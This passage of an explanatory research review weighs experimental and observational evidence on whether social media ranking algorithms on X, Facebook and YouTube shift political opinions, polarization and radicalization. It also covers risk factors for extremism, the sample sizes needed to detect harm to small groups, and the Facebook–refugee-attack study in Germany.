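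Gauthier and colleagues think the explanation is the accounts people follow. Some participants ran a browser extension that saved the first 100 posts in each of their two feeds. Conservative posts made up 17.1% of the algorithmic feed and 14.6% of the chronological one. Liberal posts were more common than conservative ones in both feeds, but the algorithm increased their share by only one percentage point. It also showed more posts from political activists and far fewer from news organizations, which made up 11.3% of the algorithmic feed and 26.7% of the chronological one.

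People who switched to the algorithmic feed were then more likely to follow conservative activists. Once someone follows an account, its posts also appear in their chronological feed. By the end of the study, the chronological feeds of people who had switched to the algorithm contained about 60% more posts from conservative accounts than those of people who had not switched. Long-term users who turned the algorithm off kept following the same accounts, so much of what had influenced them could have remained in their feeds.

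Bak-Coleman, Lewandowsky and colleagues (2025), in *Moving towards informative and actionable social media research*, use language learning to make a similar point. If long-time Duolingo users stopped using the app for a week, they would remain about as fluent as before, but it would be a mistake to conclude that the app had taught them nothing. An experiment that takes something away measures how quickly its effects fade, which may be very different from how large those effects were.

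The results fit the explanation that following new accounts changed people's opinions, but the experiment did not test this directly. Turning the algorithm on changed both whom people followed and what they thought, and the posts they saw in the algorithmic feed could have changed their opinions instead. The data on follows are also limited. Only 2,387 participants shared their account names, and 556 of them had started on the chronological feed. A stronger test would randomly remove some of the newly followed accounts and see whether people's opinions moved back.

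Another possible explanation is that the people who began on the chronological feed were different from those who began on the algorithmic one. They had rejected X's default setting, and they were slightly older, more likely to be white and to have a degree, and more likely to use X for serious news. Gauthier and colleagues reweighted each group to match the other on these characteristics and still found an effect only from turning the algorithm on. But they could not adjust for traits they had not measured. For example, people who want control over their feed might respond differently to what an algorithm shows them.

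This uncertainty affects how widely the results apply, because three quarters of the participants already used the algorithmic feed and the experiment cannot show directly what happened when they first started using it. It does not undermine the finding that the algorithm changed the first group's views, since the researchers randomly chose who would switch.

### Which users moved on X?

The shift appeared mainly among Republicans and independents, while Democrats' views hardly changed. The effect on opinions of the Trump investigations also seemed concentrated among Trump's more loyal supporters. This would make sense if people are more easily persuaded by messages they already lean toward. Gauthier and colleagues found that the algorithm increased the conservative share of political posts for Democrats too, from 5.4% to 9.3%, but these posts were still a small part of what Democrats saw.

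The researchers describe the evidence for this difference as suggestive because their sample was too small to test it reliably. It included 2,659 Republicans and independents combined. If they chose the chronological feed as often as everyone else, only about 650 of them were in the switch-on experiment. A change among Democrats was also hard to detect on some questions. For example, very few of them considered the Trump investigations unacceptable.

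Who is affected depends on what the algorithm promotes. X's algorithm favoured conservative content during the study, so the people most open to that content were on the right. An algorithm that promoted activists on both sides might affect people across the political spectrum. The study took place about nine months after Elon Musk bought Twitter and a year before he endorsed Trump, and X has since changed how it ranks posts.

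### Reducing and increasing hostile posts

Switching between two feeds changes many things at once, but other researchers have kept the algorithmic feed and changed one kind of content within it. Piccardi, Saveski and colleagues did this in the summer of 2024 with 1,256 American X users who identified as Democrats or Republicans and whose feeds contained at least 5% political posts. They reported the results in *Social Media Algorithms Can Shape Affective Polarization via Exposure to Antidemocratic Attitudes* (2024), later published in *Science*.

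A language model checked each political post for eight signs of hostility to the other party or to democracy, such as support for partisan violence or opposition to bipartisan cooperation, and flagged posts that showed at least four. Participants used their feeds normally for three days, and then a browser extension reranked them for a week. In one experiment, with 727 participants, the extension moved flagged posts far down the feeds of a randomly chosen half. In the other, with 529 participants, it added more flagged posts to the feeds of a randomly chosen half.

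The day after the experiment, the researchers asked people how warmly they felt toward the other party, on a scale from 0 to 100. Those who had seen fewer hostile posts were 2.1 points warmer than their control group, and those who had seen more were 2.5 points colder than theirs. Both confidence intervals run from near zero to more than four points, so the true effects could be very small or about twice the estimates. The researchers did not find a significant difference between Democrats and Republicans.

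Piccardi and colleagues compare these shifts to about three years of the long-term rise in American affective polarization. This comparison makes the shifts sound more lasting than the evidence supports, since nobody measured whether they persisted beyond the following day. The posts also made people angrier and sadder while they used X, but the researchers found no significant effect on emotions in the final survey.

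An earlier study, *Engagement, User Satisfaction, and the Amplification of Divisive Content on Social Media*, also found immediate reactions of this kind. It asked Twitter users how each tweet made them feel about the two political sides. Tweets from the ranked feed tended to leave them feeling better about their own side and worse about the other than tweets from the chronological feed did. These were reactions to single tweets, and many may have faded quickly.

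The best evidence on whether such effects last comes from a much longer experiment. *The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026) tested five alternative ranking systems on Facebook, Reddit and X over six months around the 2024 election. Its 9,386 participants used these sites on a computer. Some systems promoted compassionate or thoughtful posts, one also demoted insults and outrage, and another added news from reliable sources with a range of political views.

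Affective polarization fell by an average of 0.027 standard deviations across the five systems. The gap between people's feelings toward the two parties narrowed by about 1.5 points on the 100-point scale, as people became warmer toward the other party and cooler toward their own. Only two systems had statistically significant effects individually. One demoted hostile posts as well as promoting constructive ones, and the other added news.

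The result for polarization is not very secure. It was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the researchers tested ten main outcomes. If none of the outcomes had really changed and the tests were independent, there would still be about a 40% chance of at least one significant result. The finding is more credible because all five systems moved polarization in the same direction and Piccardi and colleagues had found an effect of roughly similar size. But only 3,739 people answered the last survey. The extension also could not change what participants saw on their phones, which probably made the measured effect smaller than the real one.

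### Why the experiments reached different results

The results conflict less than their headlines suggest. Gauthier and colleagues found no effect from turning the algorithm off, just as Guess and colleagues had on Facebook and Instagram. Neither study found an effect on affective polarization. Gauthier and colleagues also tested turning an algorithm on, which the Meta experiments did not, and found that it changed opinions about policy and the news.

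Past exposure cannot explain every null result. Piccardi and colleagues removed hostile posts from the feeds of existing X users, and those users' feelings toward the other party improved within a week. If years of exposure had fixed those feelings, removing the posts should have had no effect. A more plausible explanation is that a chronological feed removes the ranking but leaves much of the content that shaped people's views, because the accounts they follow keep posting. Removing hostile posts is a more direct intervention.

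The effects also depended on what researchers measured. Feelings toward the other party changed when researchers altered the amount of hostile content, but not when X users switched feeds. Opinions on the news changed when people started using X's algorithm, perhaps because the investigations into Trump were still developing and some people hadn't made up their minds. Someone's party is usually a long-standing part of their identity, and none of the feed changes on X shifted it.

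A measure of polarization can also miss a change in opinion. If everyone became more conservative by the same small amount, the distance between the two sides would stay the same. The shift on X seems to have been uneven, so it might have widened the gap on some issues, but the researchers measured polarization in feelings toward the parties.

Political content made up a much smaller share of what people saw on Facebook than on X. Nyhan and colleagues classed as political only 6.9% of what the median Facebook user saw, while about half of the posts that Gauthier and colleagues collected from X's algorithmic feed were political. The studies used different classifiers and samples, so the figures are not strictly comparable, but the gap is too large for those differences alone to explain. Reranking a feed of mostly family photos and hobby groups is less likely to change anyone's politics. The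 Facebook experiments also took place in the last weeks of a presidential campaign, when most voters had probably made up their minds.

The length of the experiments does not fully explain their different results. Piccardi's experiment found an effect after a week, whereas the Meta experiments found none after three months. The 23-minute sessions on the YouTube-like site were probably too short to reveal a gradual change, but the month-long YouTube experiment found no change in attitudes either.

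Sample size matters more. The average effect that Stray and colleagues found is less than a quarter of the smallest effect that the like-minded sources experiment could rule out. Even the news system's larger effect, 0.044 standard deviations, would have been very hard to detect among the 2,142 people in the YouTube study. "No detectable effect" in one study and "a small effect" in another can therefore both accurately describe the same underlying change.

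Comparing individuals also misses effects that spread from one person to another, which is the problem Narayanan raises. Bak-Coleman and colleagues cite an earlier Facebook experiment that encouraged people to vote. A message showing users which friends had voted produced about 60,000 additional votes directly and another 280,000 through those users' friends. Opinions may not spread in the same way, and some interactions between people could cancel out an effect instead of multiplying it.

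*Counterfactual assessment of social media interventions by separating exposure from engagement* (2026) suggests that a chronological feed could change a debate without changing the average participant's feelings. In its analysis, such a feed made the debate as a whole less segregated because users spread their attention more evenly among the accounts they already followed. Platforms might also change what politicians and influencers choose to post, since posts that the algorithm doesn't promote get less attention, but an experiment on a few thousand users cannot measure this effect.

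### Mainstream opinions and extremist views

The views that shifted on X were already common. About a fifth of the people who stayed on the chronological feed considered the Trump investigations unacceptable, and a third did not view Zelensky positively. Someone who starts giving immigration or crime a higher priority has moved toward the Republican platform, but that is very different from endorsing hatred or violence. Feeling two points colder toward the other party is an even weaker sign of extremism.

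A few of the experiments measured outcomes closer to extreme views, and none found a significant change. The like-minded sources experiment found no effect on ideological extremity. In another of the Meta experiments, removing reshared posts from people's Facebook feeds did not significantly change their support for political violence, according to Iyer. Stray and colleagues found no significant effect on support for partisan violence after six months, although their ranking systems did reduce polarization. Most of these experiments tried to make feeds less partisan or less hostile, so they provide little evidence of what a more extreme feed would do. Average effects can also miss changes in a small group of susceptible people.

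Experiments with more extreme material would raise ethical problems. Liu and colleagues, who built the YouTube-like site, considered subjects that critics of YouTube have raised, such as white nationalism and pro-ISIS videos, but chose gun control and the minimum wage partly because experiments on the other subjects could harm participants. Even the X experiment that showed participants more hostile posts did so for only a week, using posts already circulating in other participants' feeds.

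## What distinguishes the people who become more extreme?

People who support political violence tend to have seen more radical content. Thrill-seeking, low self-control and a criminal record are linked to such support about as strongly as radical content is. Researchers do not know how much of the link with radical content exists because the content changes people and how much because people with radical views look for it. A survey that followed Americans for a year found that those who became more willing to support illegal or violent action watched somewhat angrier YouTube videos, but it had enough viewing data for only 52 of them.

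### Why the same video can affect people differently

Studies of media effects usually find small averages. Meta-analyses, which combine the results of many studies, have put the correlation between violent video games and aggression at between 0.08 and 0.19, on a scale where 0 means no relationship and 1 a perfect one. Valkenburg and Peter (2013), in *The Differential Susceptibility to Media Effects Model*, reject the idea that media affect everyone alike. They argue that a person's response to the same content depends on three things:

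- Disposition includes personality, beliefs and attitudes, but also passing moods.
- Developmental stage means how far someone has matured intellectually, emotionally and socially. It matters most in childhood and early adulthood.
- Social setting ranges from family and friends to schools and the norms of a whole society.

Suppose several people watch the same video blaming immigrants for crime. A man who already resents immigrants will find it familiar and easy to follow. A 13-year-old may know too little to notice what it leaves out. A woman whose friends say the same things will hear the message from them too. If her friends laughed at it, the video would probably affect her less. Valkenburg and Peter note that people usually trust those they know more than they trust the media. But adolescents sometimes reject their parents' authority over things like friendships and media use, and a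 parent's warning can then backfire.

The model's most important claim for the dispute about algorithms is that the same traits influence both what people choose to watch and how strongly it affects them. Aggressive people, for example, may be drawn to violent programmes and also react to them more strongly. Valkenburg and Peter think there is strong evidence that traits influence people's choices, but weaker evidence that they alter the effects.

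The browsing panels found that people who watch extremist channels tend to be hostile already. If the model is right, these viewers could also be the people whom the videos affect most, so the finding is weaker evidence that the videos do little harm than some commentators infer. In the model, what people watch can also change their attitudes, and their new attitudes then influence what they watch next and how they respond to it. But someone who already holds the most extreme views has little room to become more extreme, at least in attitude.

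Valkenburg and Peter also argue that people avoid or pay less attention to content too far from what they can understand at their age. They don't apply this to politics. If it applied there, most people would ignore a neo-Nazi video but might be influenced by one slightly more extreme than what they usually watch. That would fit the critics' account of gradual escalation, although the experiment on a YouTube-like platform that tested escalating sequences on mainstream issues found no such effect.

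*Finding orchids in a field of dandelions* (2015) observes that most scholars of young people and media do not believe that media affect all young people in the same way, but their studies often fail to reflect that view.

### Radical content beside other risk factors

The broadest evidence on who becomes radical comes from two reviews led by the criminologist Michael Wolfowicz. *Cognitive and behavioral radicalization* (Wolfowicz, Litmanovitz and colleagues, 2021) combines 127 studies from 20 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly wealthy democracies. It separates radical attitudes (support for political violence) from radical behaviour (taking part in it). The distinction matters because fewer than 1% of people with radical beliefs act on them violently.

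Wolfowicz, Hasisi and Weisburd (2022), in *What are the effects of different elements of media on radicalization outcomes?*, then reviewed 53 studies of media use. The table shows correlations from both reviews. A dash means the review had no combined estimate.

| Factor | Review | Correlation with radical attitudes | Correlation with radical behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time spent online | 2021 | 0.06 | – |
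| Exposure to violent media | 2021 | 0.12 | – |
| Exposure to radical media | 2021 | 0.26 | – |
| Passive exposure to radical content online | 2022 | 0.24 | 0.23 |
| Actively seeking or engaging with radical content online | 2022 | 0.22 | 0.28 |
| Unemployment | 2021 | 0.05 | 0.19 |
| Friends who break rules or hold radical views | 2021 | 0.17 | 0.30 |
| Low self-control | 2021 | 0.25 | 0.28 |
| Criminal history | 2021 | 0.29 | 0.35 |
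| Thrill-seeking | 2021 | 0.31 | 0.19 |
| Belief that one's own group is superior | 2021 | 0.34 | – |

The 2022 review found almost no correlation between radical attitudes and general media use (0.01 for watching television and 0.02 for using Facebook). Exposure to specifically radical content has a clearer link, but no factor in the table is nearly strong enough to predict who will become radical. A correlation of 0.26 means that differences in exposure account statistically for about 7% of the variation in attitudes.

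For behaviour, radical content looks about as important as low self-control, but this comparison is shaky. Of the four estimates behind the 0.23 correlation for passive exposure, two measured social media use in general. The two that measured radical content had a combined correlation of 0.17. The link was also weaker in studies that compared terrorists with other people (0.13) than in those that asked people about their own violence (0.32), although the difference could be due to chance.

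Social ties can raise or lower the risk. *Is radicalization a family issue?*, a review of family influences, found more radicalization among people with extremist relatives and less among those with a strong commitment to their families. In the 2021 review, radical attitudes had correlations of −0.13 with attachment to school and −0.12 with parental supervision. These correlations are modest, and radical views may partly be the cause, since a teenager who adopts them may drift away from school and parents.

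Most of these studies relied on people's memories of what they had seen, and people are also poor judges of how it affected them. In interviews described by Wolfowicz and colleagues, imprisoned terrorism offenders said the media had little effect on their own beliefs but significantly influenced other people. Researchers therefore can't identify susceptible people just by asking who feels influenced.

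Experiments avoid this problem, but the 2022 review found only four, covering 12 samples and about 3,200 people. On average, a single exposure to material that researchers thought might radicalize people increased radical attitudes by 0.08 standard deviations, with a confidence interval from −0.03 to 0.19. An effect of that size would move someone from the middle of the group to about the 53rd percentile. The combined effect was 0.19 in studies that reported group averages and −0.10 in those that reported only regression results.

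The material was mostly mild, including news stories, political messages and clips from action films. Only one experiment used explicit propaganda, an Islamic State video of about six minutes. Experiments with such propaganda raise obvious ethical objections, but without them we know very little about the effect of watching it repeatedly.

Some of the experiments tested whether susceptibility differs between people. The estimated effect was 0.13 standard deviations among people with aggressive personalities, compared with 0.08 among all participants. The differential susceptibility model predicts a difference in this direction, but the difference is small and the confidence intervals overlap almost entirely.

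*An international tournament of risk factors for radical intentions* (Bélanger, Gómez and colleagues, September 2026) took the 2021 review's 12 strongest correlates of willingness to use political violence and tested them together on 10,407 people in 40 countries. Three stood out in every type of analysis: finding moral justifications for violence, a rigid passion for a cause that takes over a person's life, and a feeling that others discriminate against one's group. The first two also stood out among 80 imprisoned jihadists in Spain, but the link with perceived discrimination was weaker.

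The absence of media from the 12 factors is not evidence that media exposure is unimportant. The 2021 review had no combined estimate of the link between media exposure and radical intentions, so exposure could not have made the list. It is unsurprising that people who can justify violence are more willing to use it, since the two are close in meaning. The participants were mostly ordinary supporters of a governing party or members of a majority religion. Bélanger and colleagues acknowledge that their survey cannot show what causes radical intentions because it took place at a single point in time.

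### 52 people who became more extreme

Learning who changes requires tracking the same people over time. Chandio and Nithyanand did this for a year with 1,100 American adults who followed the news at least sometimes. Each person answered questions about two issues picked at random from race, abortion, immigration, vaccines and climate change.

For each issue, people rated four statements on a seven-point scale. One was that they would support an organization fighting for their beliefs about abortion "even if it sometimes breaks the law", and another was that they would continue to support it if it sometimes turned to violence. The researchers averaged the four answers for each issue, calculated how much each average had changed after a year, and kept the larger of each person's two changes.

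The researchers labelled people "more extreme" if this figure was more than one standard deviation above the mean, or about 1.45 points. This group had 158 people, and another 855 counted as "unchanged". The remaining 87 had become less extreme on both issues, and the researchers left them out of the comparison.

YouGov, which ran the panel, also supplied the participants' YouTube viewing histories. Many people watched little or nothing, and the researchers excluded anyone with fewer than 50 videos. This left 52 people in the more extreme group and 286 in the unchanged group. Those who became more extreme averaged fewer videos (1,447) than those who did not change (1,894).

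The researchers then measured the language in each video's title and transcript with software that mostly counts words from lists associated with anger, grievance, power and other themes. Videos watched by the more extreme group contained 6.8% more language of anger and 13% more language of grievance, meaning complaints of unfair treatment. They contained 5.8% less language about out-groups, though one would expect more of it if videos attacking other groups were driving the change. The other differences were under 2%.

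These differences are less certain than the paper's significance tests suggest. The researchers repeatedly drew a random person and then one of that person's videos, and ran the tests on the thousands of videos this produced. This method stops a few heavy viewers from dominating the averages, but it treats the videos as thousands of independent observations when those on one side of the comparison came from only 52 people. Even a 0.2% change in negative language from one quarter to the next counts as statistically significant in the paper. A test that treated each person as one observation would be far less likely to find a difference significant, and some of these differences might not hold up.

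The labelling rule also makes people look as if they have become more extreme, because it keeps the larger of each person's two changes. In the same way, rolling two dice and keeping the higher number gives a higher average than rolling one. The average change on individual issues was 0.06 to 0.13 points, but the average of people's larger changes was 0.47. Some of the 52 may just have answered one set of questions a little differently the second time. A person who became much more extreme on one issue and much less extreme on the other could also count as "more extreme".

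The "more extreme" label describes how much someone's views changed. Someone who moved from 1 to 2.5 on the seven-point scale would be in the "more extreme" group while still disagreeing with illegal and violent action, and someone who fully supported violence in both years would be in the "unchanged" group. Supporting an organization that sometimes breaks the law might also mean approving of a sit-in. The study therefore describes people who became more tolerant of lawbreaking for a cause, and we don't know how many of them became extremists in the ordinary sense.

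Among people who became more extreme, angry language in the videos they watched fell by 31% between the first and last quarters of the year, and the language of grievance fell by 20%. Angry language rose by 11% in the videos watched by people whose views stayed stable. The more extreme group's viewing could still have had an effect, because a steady supply of angry videos might change someone gradually, or earlier videos might have a delayed influence.

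Chandio and Nithyanand also looked for channels that the more extreme group watched unusually often. They found 34, and their videos contained 39.8% more angry language than those from 203 comparison channels. But news and politics channels, such as CNN, Fox, MSNBC and *The Ben Shapiro Show*, made up 70% of these channels and 34% of the comparison channels, which included more entertainment such as *The Kelly Clarkson Show*. Much of the gap in anger could therefore reflect the difference between political news and celebrity interviews. The analysis also excluded channels with fewer than ten viewers in the study, so it probably missed the fringe channels that most concern critics.

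Finally, the researchers tested whether channels lead their audiences or follow them, using Granger causality, which checks whether past values of one series help predict another. In the more extreme group, angry language in newly published videos helped predict angry language in what people watched up to three days later, and the reverse was also true. The paper suggests that channels and viewers may have reinforced each other's anger. But a major event such as Russia's invasion of Ukraine could change both what channels publish and what people watch. The researchers also tried several time lags and reported the one with the strongest result, which makes chance findings more likely. They say the analysis does not establish causality.

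The study still connects what individuals watched with how their views changed, which the browsing panels could not do. Its results suggest that people who became more tolerant of illegal or violent action may have watched more videos about grievances. Without random assignment, it cannot show that the videos caused the change. A larger study that also examined people who became less extreme would show whether watching angry videos is associated with radicalization in particular or with changing one's mind in general.

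### Did hostility or exposure come first?

The main dispute over these correlations is whether the radical content or the radical views came first. Wolfowicz and colleagues describe three possibilities: radical content may persuade people, people with radical views may look for it, or something else, such as being young, male or impulsive, may lead to both. All three could be true at once.

Most of the evidence cannot distinguish between them. Of the 49 non-experimental studies in the 2022 review, 45 measured media exposure and radicalization at the same time. One of the two studies that followed people over time found no remaining link between media exposure and later radical attitudes after adjusting for earlier beliefs and exposure to violence. One study is not conclusive, but similar adjustments have also greatly reduced the apparent effects of media in research on crime.

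However, adjusting for earlier beliefs can hide part of the effect. If a boy watches racist videos at 14, adopts their views, and joins a study at 16, researchers who adjust for his beliefs at 16 will measure only what the videos do to him after that. They will treat any change from the previous two years as part of his disposition.

The YouTube panel has the same limitation, because Chen and colleagues could not see what people had watched before the 2018 survey measured their hostility. Participants' racial resentment stayed stable over the next two years, which suggests that few of them were changing much. But a handful could have changed a lot without affecting the overall result.

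Researchers could learn more by surveying young people before most of them had seen any extreme content, recording what their feeds showed them over several years, and repeating the survey often enough to see whether their opinions or their viewing habits changed first. Randomly altering some of the feeds would help separate the algorithm's influence from that of friends, family and events. Such a study would have to be very large, because few participants would become extreme.

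Even if hostility usually comes first, the content may still be dangerous. It could give people who already hold radical beliefs encouragement, companions and practical reasons to act. Wolfowicz and colleagues note that most risk factors are more strongly linked to attitudes than to behaviour, whereas exposure to radical content is linked about equally to both. They see this as a hint that exposure may help turn beliefs into action. The evidence is weak because the estimates for behaviour come from only a few studies, but it fits Nyhan's view that mobilization does more harm than widespread persuasion. If exposure does work this way, a study that measured only attitudes could find no change in a person who was becoming more likely to commit violence.

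### Adolescents and people in distress

There are good reasons to expect adolescents to be more susceptible than adults, but little direct evidence that they are. According to Valkenburg and Peter, evidence that developmental stage changes how people respond to media is scarce. The experiments in the 2022 review provide some evidence that younger people are more susceptible. The effects on radical attitudes were about 0.08 standard deviations larger for each ten-year decrease in age, which is as large as the average effect across all the samples. But this comparison covers only 11 samples, and the studies used different materials, so age may not be the reason for the difference.

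Distress is not a simple marker of susceptibility either. In the 2021 review, depression had a correlation of zero with radical attitudes across ten samples and about 9,000 people, and anxiety had a correlation of 0.04. Post-traumatic stress had a higher correlation, 0.23, but from only two samples. These figures do not show whether depressed people respond more strongly to extremist videos, but they suggest that treating everyone with poor mental health as a potential extremist would be a mistake.

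The clearest example of a link between distress and what a feed shows involves posts about eating disorders, rather than extreme content that promotes hatred or violence. Internal research at Meta, reported in 2025, found that teenagers who were unhappy with their bodies saw more content related to eating disorders than other teenagers did. As with extreme content, the order of events is unclear. The posts may have made teenagers unhappier, their unhappiness may have led the platform to show them more of these posts, or both.

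It is hard to say that these teenagers sought the content. Suppose a girl who has begun to worry about her weight sees a post about a very thin model. She did not search for it, and she does not like it or follow the account, but she looks at it for ten seconds because it upsets her. A system that ranks posts by predicted engagement may treat those ten seconds as interest and show her something similar, which she also looks at. She never asked for a feed full of such posts and might have refused if offered one.

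Her worry made her stop at the first post, and her reaction led the system to send more, so she didn't come across them just by chance. Another girl might have scrolled past the same post and never seen another. Valkenburg and Peter count moods among the dispositions that influence both what people watch and how it affects them, so the worry that brings the girl more of these posts may also be what makes them harmful to her.

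People like her don't fit the usual explanations, in which viewers either want the content or come across it by accident. A browsing panel would record her as a heavy viewer, and a researcher could easily conclude that the algorithm had given her what she wanted. Researchers could make the same mistake with extreme content. A lonely boy might linger on a video that blames women for his loneliness because it describes how he feels, long before he agrees with it. To find out how often this happens, researchers could ask teenagers about loneliness, anger and humiliation, then check how much extreme content appears in their feeds over the following months. They would also need to ask whether the teenagers wanted to see it, since watch time doesn't measure that.

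## Can a small average effect hide serious harm?

A small average effect can hide serious harm. If a feed made 1% of its users much more extreme and didn't affect the rest, the average effect would be close to zero, and the experiments on feeds and opinions were too small to detect it. A small group can also harm people who never see extreme content, for example by attacking them. But the average would also be near zero if feeds changed nobody, so separate evidence is needed to show that feeds cause either kind of harm.

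### If one person in a hundred changes

Suppose a new ranking system moves 1% of users one standard deviation toward extreme views and has no effect on the other 99%. The average effect is 0.01 standard deviations. If every American adult used the system, it would move about 2.6 million people a full standard deviation toward extreme views.

A trial needs a true effect at least 2.8 times its standard error to have an 80% chance of detecting it at the usual 5% significance level (Gelman, Hullman and Kennedy, 2023, *Causal quartets*). With two groups of *n* people each, the standard error of the difference between their averages is √(2/*n*) standard deviations. Detecting an effect of 0.01 standard deviations therefore takes about 157,000 people in each group, the value of *n* at which 2.8 × √(2/*n*) = 0.01.

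The table shows how quickly the required size grows as the susceptible group shrinks.

| Share of participants who shift by one standard deviation | Average effect (standard deviations) | People needed in each group (approximate) |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 0.20 | 390 |
| 10% | 0.10 | 1,600 |
| 5% | 0.05 | 6,300 |
| 1% | 0.01 | 157,000 |
| 0.25% | 0.0025 | 2.5 million |

Several of the main feed experiments had between 5,000 and 9,000 participants in total. A trial of that size, split into two equal groups, would have a 6% to 8% chance of finding a significant effect in the 1% example. The chance would be 5% if the system had no effect, so a null result would provide almost no evidence about whether the 1% exist.

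Null results are much better evidence against a widespread shift than against serious harm to a small group. The experiment on like-minded sources on Facebook could rule out an average effect of 0.12 standard deviations. That excludes a shift of one standard deviation in 12% of users, unless other users moved the opposite way.

Gelman and colleagues illustrate the problem with four graphs that show the same average effect. In one, the effect is the same for everybody, and in another, it varies a little from person to person. In the third, some people move up and others move down, and in the last, most people don't change but a few change a lot. A researcher who compares only the averages of two groups cannot distinguish these patterns.

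Researchers often look for such differences by comparing subgroups, like strong and weak partisans. But Gelman and colleagues point out that, under some reasonable assumptions, estimating a difference in effects takes 16 times as many people as estimating the average effect. A feed experiment that finds no significant difference between groups may have had too few people to detect one.

The harm also depends on how extreme the 1% were to begin with. A shift of one standard deviation changes the average by the same amount wherever a person starts. It would make someone in the middle of the population more extreme than about 84% of people, which may mean little more than stronger partisanship. Someone who was already more extreme than 98% of people would end up more extreme than 99.9%.

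### People who don't volunteer

Volunteer samples make the problem worse if susceptible people are less likely to take part. In Chen and colleagues' YouTube study, people chosen for their resentful views were about a quarter as likely as the national sample to install the browser extension. If susceptible people were just as reluctant to join a trial, they would make up about 0.25% of participants instead of 1%, and the trial would need about 2.5 million people in each group.

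Weighting the sample by age, sex or party would not solve this unless those characteristics identified the susceptible people. Age can also matter because participants in social media trials are typically adults, as Felton (2026) observes in *Notes on Randomized Controlled Trials for Studying Social Media Harms*. If adolescents are more susceptible, an experiment on adults will underestimate the effect on all users.

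Researchers could instead recruit people at higher risk. If 20% of the participants were susceptible, a trial would need only about 390 people in each group. However, the known risk factors predict radical views only weakly, so such a group would be hard to find, and deliberately increasing its members' exposure to extreme content would be hard to justify. A safer design would reduce extreme content for a random half of the people who view it most. Budak and colleagues ask platforms to help with experiments on these heavy consumers. If reducing the content had no effect, though, earlier exposure might already have caused lasting harm.

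Platforms have enough users for the larger trials too. Kalra's experiment in India involved 8 million people. The outcome is difficult to measure, because a platform can automatically record what millions of people watch and share, but it has to ask them what they believe.

### Effects on people outside the treatment group

Even a very large trial can miss harm that reaches its control group. Narayanan raises this problem about elections and public trust. If a man's new feed leads him to abuse his Muslim neighbours online, he may hurt people in both groups equally, and comparing the groups would then miss that harm.

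In discussing teenagers' mental health, Felton distinguishes between local and global interventions. In a local intervention, one teenager leaves social media while her friends stay. A global intervention changes the habits of a whole generation, which affects even teenagers who never open an account. Most trials test local interventions, while the public debate is usually about global ones.

One solution is to assign whole groups of connected people to the same feed. Bak-Coleman and colleagues say that social media companies have tested product features this way for years, but randomized individuals when they worked with academics to study political effects. Assigning groups can capture effects that spread within a group, but it reduces statistical power because each group counts as roughly one observation. Spillovers can also reduce harm, for example if people react against an extremist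 among them and become more tolerant.

### A few accounts and their followers

Some of the clearest evidence that a small group can reach many others comes from research on false news. *Supersharers of fake news on Twitter* (Baribi-Bartov, Swire-Thompson and Grinberg, 2024) studied 664,391 registered American voters who were active on Twitter from August to November 2020. Of these, 2,107 people, or 0.3%, posted 80% of the links to fake news sites. A survey of 1,000 of these voters would include about three of the 2,107.

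Of the voters, 5.2% followed at least one supersharer. Among the tenth of voters with the most fake news in their networks, the figure was 22.1%. On average, 4.11% of the political links available to a supersharer's follower led to fake news sites, compared with 1.66% for the whole panel.

The 80% figure still exaggerates supersharers' influence, because it refers to links posted, and their followers also get links from many other accounts. On average, about 24% of the fake news that a follower could have seen came from supersharers, and 11% of followers had no other source of it. The researchers counted what the accounts people followed had posted, but they did not know which tweets people saw, and they did not measure whether anyone's opinions changed.

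The supersharers' average age was 58, and 59% were women, whereas stories about online radicalization usually feature young men. Baribi-Bartov and colleagues found little sign of automation. About three quarters of the supersharers' tweets were retweets, which they seem to have made by hand.

Comments give a vocal minority another way to reach people who don't follow them. Donati and Song (2026), in *The Influence of the Vocal Few*, tested this with advertisements for Color of Change, an American racial justice organization. They showed its posts to about a million Facebook users and randomly varied whether a post had no comments, two supportive comments, two opposing comments or one of each. The comments came from real users who had seen the posts in an earlier campaign.

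Posts with opposing comments received about 43% more reactions, comments and shares than posts with no comments, and 15% more clicks on the link. Supportive comments had little effect on either. Only a small fraction of users did any of these things, so the absolute increases were tiny. But a system that ranks by engagement might show the post and its hostile comments to more people. The experiment did not test this, because the researchers set the advertisements to reach as many people as possible regardless of engagement.

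In a separate survey experiment, Donati and Song found that opposing comments made people's views of the organization and related issues less progressive. The comments also reduced donations to the organization by 7.2%, with no significant difference between Democrats and Republicans. Criticizing a racial justice campaign is not extreme in itself, so this is evidence about how much a few commenters can influence readers, and only indirectly about extremism.

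### Facebook and attacks on refugees in Germany

The most serious harm in this debate is violence, which very few people commit. Müller and Schwarz (2019), in *Fanning the Flames of Hate*, studied 3,335 incidents directed at refugees in Germany between January 2015 and early 2017. Two thirds involved damage to refugee homes, and about 760 were assaults or arson. If each assault or arson attack involved five different people (an invented figure), the attackers would make up about one in 18,000 German adults, so a survey of public attitudes would almost certainly miss them.

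Müller and Schwarz tested whether hostility on Facebook led to more attacks. They counted the weekly posts about refugees on the page of Alternative for Germany (AfD), an anti-immigration party, and estimated what share of each municipality's population was active on that page. In weeks with more of these posts, attacks rose more in municipalities where a larger share of people used the page.

This could happen without any influence from Facebook. For instance, people in places with many AfD supporters might react more strongly to the same television news. The researchers adjusted for differences such as the AfD's vote share and the proportion of immigrants, and also tried two other approaches.

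First, they measured general Facebook use by looking at use of the page for Nutella, a chocolate spread popular across Germany, instead of the AfD page. The pattern remained. Second, they examined weeks when Facebook had major outages and places where the internet failed. The link between posts about refugees and attacks disappeared during both kinds of disruption. It was also weaker in weeks when the European football championship, Brexit or Donald Trump's election dominated the news.

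An earlier draft drew wide attention in August 2018, when the *New York Times* reported that attacks rose by about 50% where Facebook use was one standard deviation above the national average. Techdirt's *Dubious Studies And Easy Headlines* noted that a newer version of the paper had already reduced the estimate to 35%. It also relayed the statistician Dean Eckles's objections that the paper had checked the robustness of its correlations but not of its results from outages, and that one of its methods for calculating uncertainty works badly with as few as 16 groups, the number of German states.

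Other critics focused on the Nutella measure. Marginal Revolution's *Is Facebook causing anti-refugee attacks in Germany?* (2018) endorsed the technology analyst Ben Thompson's doubts about using it to separate Facebook use from right-wing ideology. Schwarz told Tidey (2018), in *High Facebook usage linked to anti-refugee attacks in Germany*, that the researchers would have used real data on Facebook use in each municipality if any had been available. The choice of Nutella is defensible, because they only needed a page whose fans had no particular politics. The small number of people the measures identified is a bigger worry. In the 2019 version, the average municipality had fewer than eight identified users of the AfD page and fewer than five of the Nutella page.

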